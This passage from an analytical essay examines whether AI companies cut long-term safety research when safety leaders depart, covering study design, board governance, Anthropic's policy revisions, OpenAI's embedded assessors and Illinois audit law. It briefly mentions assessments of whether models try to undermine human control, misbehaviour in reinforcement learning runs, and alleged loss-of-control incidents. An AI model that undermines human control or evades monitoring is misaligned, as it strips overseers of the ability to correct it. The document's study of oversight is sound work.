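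Acharya and colleagues write that voicing complaints is "probably an easy way to get fired," so their model relies on reduced effort instead. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He said the company told him he was fired for the way he communicated with METR, but he believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think. OpenAI cited a "significant breach of trust" and denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

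Outsiders can't tell who is right. But if colleagues believe Korbak, they will probably be more cautious about speaking up, even if OpenAI's account is true.

### What a direct test would need

The closest existing data are in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, 2024). Delaney collected the safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, sorted them by subject, and asked which subjects the companies had reason to pursue. The paper does not cover departures.

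Someone could match his list to the dates leaders left, but the numbers are small. He found 80 papers in 31 months, or about five per company every six months. If papers appear at random times and the three companies publish equally often, a company that has changed nothing will publish two or fewer in about one of every nine six-month periods. A drop from five papers to two after a resignation would therefore be very weak evidence that the company had changed.

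Companies may also keep doing research but stop publishing it. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports some evidence of a general decline in published AI research between 2023 and 2024, and a particularly steep one at Google DeepMind. Demis Hassabis ran DeepMind throughout those years and for some time afterwards, so his departure probably doesn't explain the fall there.

Some slow-paying safety work barely exists, and a departing leader can't cut research that her company never funded. Delaney found few or no papers on the safety of many AI systems interacting with one another, for example, and didn't expect companies to become much more interested in the subject.

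A proper test would therefore need the companies' own records. For each safety project, researchers would want monthly staff numbers and computing time, along with an estimate, made in advance, of when the project was likely to produce useful results. They should follow projects and people rather than teams, because a team can disappear while its work continues.

A study would need three dates for each exit: when the leader first thought she would probably leave, when she told the company, and her last day. The first date matters most and is the hardest to find. Asking people after they have left is unreliable, since someone who resigned in anger may remember deciding earlier than she did. A better method would be to ask every leader each quarter how likely she is to be in the same job in two years. An outside researcher could keep the answers secret from the company.

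Researchers would then compare each departing leader's projects with similar projects under a leader who stayed. Suppose computing time for a departing leader's research that is slow to produce results falls from 100 units a month to 70 during her last six months, while similar research under the other leader falls from 100 to 85. A company-wide cut could account for 15 of the 30 lost units. If the departing leader's work that produces results quickly also fell by 10 units more than the other leader's, waning interest or influence could account for another 10, and only 5 would look like a horizon effect. Researchers would still have to check who ordered the cut.

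Unexpected exits would make a useful comparison. A leader dismissed without warning didn't expect to leave, so an earlier fall in her projects can't be a horizon effect. The illness study by Aktas and colleagues is the model for the opposite case, in which a leader's expected time in the job shrinks for reasons unrelated to the company.

Temporary absences could show how much a team depends on its defender. *Evaluating the Impact of The Boss* (Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon, 2012) measured chief executives' absences by the number of days they spent in hospital. Companies did worse while their chief executives were ill, and the absences affected investment as well as profits. Parental leave could provide a similar test at an AI company. A safety lead who takes four months off and expects to return has much the same horizon as before. If her team's computing time falls while she is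 away and recovers when she comes back, the team needs her to defend it.

### Why a few dozen exits would give weak answers

Even with perfect records, there may be too few cases. If researchers found 40 exits at five companies, perhaps 10 would be relevant to the horizon argument, because most would involve people who left at short notice or had no control over budgets.

Safety teams grow and shrink for many reasons. If six-month changes in a project's computing time have a standard deviation of 30%, then comparing 10 departing leaders with 10 who stayed gives a margin of error of almost 30 percentage points. The true cut would have to be about 40% for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

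The exits are also not independent. Nine of the ten safety leads in the earlier table worked at OpenAI, and several left during the same few months of 2026. If 40 exits were spread evenly over five companies, and company-wide events accounted for a fifth of the variation in outcomes, the exits would provide about as much information as 17 independent ones.

Comparing teams within the same company removes the effect of those shared events but creates another problem. If five researchers move from the departing leader's team to the comparison team, the difference in the teams' sizes changes by ten, although the company has as many safety researchers as before. Something like this probably happened when OpenAI moved Superalignment's remaining staff to other teams.

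Comparing whole companies avoids that problem, but there are only five of them. If one company had a wave of exits, there would be a one in five chance that its safety spending then fell the most, even if the exits had no effect.

The quarterly survey would help more than waiting for further exits, because it would also cover leaders who stay. With 60 leaders answering for two years, researchers would have up to 480 answers and could see whether a leader's slow projects shrink when she becomes less confident of staying. But those answers would come from only 60 people at five companies, and a leader might lose confidence because her projects were already shrinking.

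## What could protect slow-paying safety work when leaders leave?

The most useful protection would be guaranteed staff and computing power that the remaining leaders could not easily take back. AI companies' current safeguards mostly cover testing and releasing models, which brings benefits quickly. Changing departing leaders' pay would probably have done little for OpenAI's Superalignment team, because its leaders wanted more computing power and other executives refused it.

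The table matches possible measures to the causes they could address. The entries are judgements, not findings.

| Measure | If the leaver has a short horizon | If the work loses its defender | If leaders who stay don't want the work | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay at risk after exit | Helps | No help | No help | The board and the executive together |
| Resources fixed in advance | Helps | Helps | Helps if binding | Whoever fixed them |
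| Planned succession | May make things worse | Helps | No help | The chief executive |
| Written company policy | Helps if it covers research | Helps if it covers research | Little help | The company's board |
| Board safety committee | Helps if it sees budgets | Helps if it sees budgets | Helps if it can overrule managers | The board |
| Outside assessors | Help if they examine research | Help if they examine research | Help only through publicity | The company, when the contract ends |
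| Audits required by law | Help if they examine research | Help if they examine research | Help mainly through publicity | Lawmakers |

### Pay, budgets and successors

Requiring an executive to keep her shares after she leaves can make her less likely to cut work that pays off later, although Marinovic and Varas doubt that companies gain much from this. It doesn't protect research that mostly benefits the public, and it doesn't help a safety lead who has no budget. For example, locking up Jan Leike's OpenAI shares until 2030 would not have given Superalignment more chips.

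Companies can also misuse pay that they can still withhold or take back, as OpenAI's past threat to departing employees' vested shares showed. Someone with millions of dollars at stake may keep quiet about the cuts to safety work she saw. Deferred pay should therefore depend on fixed dates or measured results, not on whether the company approves of what she says.

A guaranteed budget protects slow-paying safety work whether the departing leader eases off or her successor lacks influence. In the earlier example, long-term research started with $10 million of computing time a quarter and lost $28 million around the time a safety lead left. A guaranteed minimum of $9 million a quarter would have reduced the loss to $10 million.

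OpenAI's 20% computing pledge was too vague to work this way. Sam Altman reaffirmed it in August 2024, after the company had dissolved the team. By then the 20% was for "safety measures", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*. A company could meet a promise that broad entirely with testing before launches. A firmer promise would state the computing time for each quarter, define the research that counts, and require consent from someone outside management to change it. It should probably cover a field of research instead of one project, so that the company can still drop a project that fails.

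Planned succession lets a new lead learn the job, and get to know the executives who allocate computing power, before the old one goes. But it also means the old lead makes decisions knowing she will leave. If she gives a year's notice, she will take part in about four quarterly reviews before she goes, but with two weeks' notice she will probably take part in none. A company could reduce this problem by immediately giving a newly named successor the final say over long projects.

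### Which boards restrain a retiring chief executive?

Cheng's study suggests that pay committees reward retiring chief executives for keeping research going. Liu and Liu asked which boards do this well. Of their 13,606 yearly observations of S&P 1500 companies, only 5,589 had the data needed for the R&D test. About 8% of those, or roughly 450, came from a chief executive's last two years before retirement.

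At a company with a typical board, R&D spending was no lower in the two years before the chief executive retired than at other times. It was lower in those years where the chief executive was powerful. Liu and Liu's measure of power mostly reflects how many directors joined after the chief executive took over. Companies with more powerful chief executives spent slightly more on R&D than other companies in ordinary years, but slightly less in the two years before retirement.

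The difference is modest. If the power score has the usual scale, companies whose chief executive was one standard deviation more powerful than average tended to spend an extra 0.2% of assets on R&D in ordinary years and 0.1% of assets less before the executive retired. Average R&D spending was about 4% of assets. At a company with $1 billion of assets, the change between the two periods would be about $3 million a year.

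Retiring chief executives also cut research spending more where directors had served longer, perhaps because directors become friendly over time with the managers they oversee. On the same scale, this effect would be 1.5% of assets, more than a third of average research spending, which seems too large to take literally. The proportion of outside directors made no detectable difference.

These results don't show that replacing directors would protect research. Liu and Liu compared different companies rather than following each one over time, so Cazier's objection applies to their study too. Their power score also tends to rise the longer a chief executive stays, because new directors gradually replace the old ones, so high scores may just reflect long tenures at mature companies. They also tested six board features. Even if none mattered, there would be about a one in four chance that at least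 one would appear statistically significant, although two did, which is less likely to happen by chance.

The study also covers only chief executives who retire, so it provides little evidence about a safety lead who resigns, or about founders who stay and refuse to fund her work. Still, it gives some reason to ask who chose a safety committee's members, as well as whether they are formally independent. At OpenAI, most directors joined after Altman became chief executive.

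### Can a company bind its future leaders?

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. Its members do not work for the safety lead, so the committee would continue after she left. To protect slow-paying research, it would also need to see how much computing time that research gets and have the power to object when executives cut it.

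Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust helps choose the company's directors, and its members have no financial stake in the company. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the Trust the power to request outside reviews of the company's reports on catastrophic risk and to approve the reviewers. Anthropic must also brief the Trust regularly. These powers do not depend on any one safety lead, but Anthropic can change the policy that grants them.

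Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has already changed a great deal. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes it as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless safeguards keep the risks acceptable. In February 2026 Anthropic released version 3.0, which it calls a voluntary framework and which dropped Anthropic's promise to stop unilaterally if it could not show that the risks were acceptable.

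Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports that explain why it is going ahead. They cover the overall risk from AI and the marginal risk, which is how much Anthropic adds. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that the company could therefore report that the industry's risks are unacceptably high and still proceed. If it proceeds partly because of its marginal risk, the board and the Trust must both approve.

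No leader's exit explains the change. Dario Amodei was still chief executive, and in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the person who led the revision described pushing for it for about a year. The post argues that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if its rivals did not make similar ones. In the LessWrong discussion of the post, a critic replied that the old policy had read as unconditional and that making it conditional was a "massive" change.

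Anthropic's board had to approve changes to the original policy after consulting the Trust. That rule could protect the promise to pause only while the directors wanted to keep that promise.

A firm promise to pause can protect slow research even if it doesn't mention budgets. The earlier project cost $10 million but returned only $5 million to the company, because most of the benefit went to the public. Suppose the company can't release another product, which would bring it $8 million, until that research is finished. Funding the research now brings the company $13 million, so a profit-seeking leader who is staying will fund it. A leader who expects to leave before the release may still refuse, but the obstacle is now their short horizon rather than the externality, and deferred pay could address that. If the company can release the product anyway, it loses this extra reason to fund the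 research.

Not every revision has weakened the policy. One made two months after version 3.0 gave the Trust new powers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists further changes, including one to the threshold for AI that automates AI research. Rules that change this often last only as long as the people who approve the changes support them.

Anthropic also publishes dated safety goals. In February 2026 it gave itself until 1 January 2027 to build an internal system for finding ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. The system had to do at least as well as all the participants in its public reward scheme combined. Anthropic met the goal in October, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. Because the company keeps a public record of changed goals, a new leader would find it harder to drop one quietly.

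That goal was due in less than a year, so even a leader with a fairly short horizon could expect to take credit for it. Anthropic also aimed to launch several "moonshot" research projects. It met that goal by April, then set more detailed goals for the projects themselves. The later goals matter more, because a departing leader can easily launch a long project and leave others to find the money for it.

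### OpenAI's outside assessors

In September 2026 Altman promised to match Anthropic's pledge to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to employees', but the four agreements OpenAI announced in November offer less.

| Assessor | Length | What it will examine | An important limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | 4 months | Whether models try to undermine human control, and whether anyone would notice | It needs OpenAI's involvement before substantive talks with staff who are not pre-approved |
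| Transluce | 6 weeks | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests are good enough | It cannot publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| METR | – | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The scope is narrower than METR proposed |
| Goodfire | – | What happens inside models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticises OpenAI for approving the members of some teams and choosing which staff they meet. (The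 magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright.)

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. Some restrictions are reasonable because the assessors will see valuable secrets, but a company that chooses whom they meet could keep them away from the researchers whose long-term projects it has cut.

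The assessors have some protection against pressure. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI, and will publish what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information from its public report, but the Safety and Security Committee will receive the full version. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a similar right for Apollo to explain the limits on its work publicly. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

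OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). The delay makes sense for a security hole, and it would do little harm to a report on neglected research, because the company could not make up for two lost years in a few weeks.

A bigger drawback for slow-paying work is that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, as thezvi notes. If the company repeated its 20% pledge, none of the assessors would be responsible for checking whether it kept it.

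In October, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, its main contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI still signed an agreement with METR the next month, so the work did not depend on him alone, though this is only a small test of whether the programme can survive losing a supporter. His departure probably doesn't explain the agreement's narrow terms, because Mikita Balesni, another of the dismissed researchers, said the terms under discussion in his own last week at OpenAI were already "not even close" to Altman's promise.

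Keeping the programme going may be harder than starting it. Transluce's six weeks of work begin in early December and could be over by mid-January. The two organisations intend to follow this with an assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, but they have not settled the details. A new executive who disliked the arrangement could let it expire without breaking a contract.

METR has tried a type of review better suited to spotting slow decline. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR examined whole companies instead of individual models, and it intends to repeat these reviews periodically. Repeated reviews could show what changed after a leader left, if they covered research spending. But the companies approved which of their private information METR could publish, and they could decline to take part next time.

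Outside assessment also lets former insiders keep defending slow-paying safety work. Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team until it closed, now heads AVERI, an AI auditing organisation launched in January 2026. Its founding framework defines four levels of assurance for audits, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). OpenAI can't reorganise Brundage's new team, though he can no longer argue for long-term work in the company's meetings. His influence now depends on whether companies act on what auditors find. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on companies' decisions.

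### Audits required by law

An Illinois law will require annual independent audits from 2028. It is more durable than the voluntary measures because a company's leaders cannot revise it the way Anthropic revised its policy, and the audits would continue even if the safety lead, the chief executive and the law's original sponsors all left.

It will arrive too late for many current safety leads. The heads of OpenAI's safety teams have stayed in the role for a median of 13 months, so if that pattern continued, most of today's leads would leave theirs before 2028.

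Congress could also override the law before the audits begin. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi discusses a leaked draft federal bill, written by Anthropic, that would replace significant parts of state law with federal rules. Whether Illinois's audits survived would depend on the bill's final wording and on whether the federal rules required something similar. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) sets out his principles for legislation and writes that keeping control of AI depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold back a model when something looks wrong.

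States can also act through the courts. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A court order could bind OpenAI no matter who ran it, but a case about past incidents seems more likely to lead to better security and testing than to funding for research that takes ten years.

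Annual audits could better protect long-term safety research if auditors recorded the staff and computing time that each company gives to work not expected to produce results for at least two years. If a safety lead left in March 2029 and her successor's budget was cut in June, the next audit could reveal the cut within about a year, long before anyone missed the results. But a company that no longer wanted the research could accept the bad report and not restore the budget.
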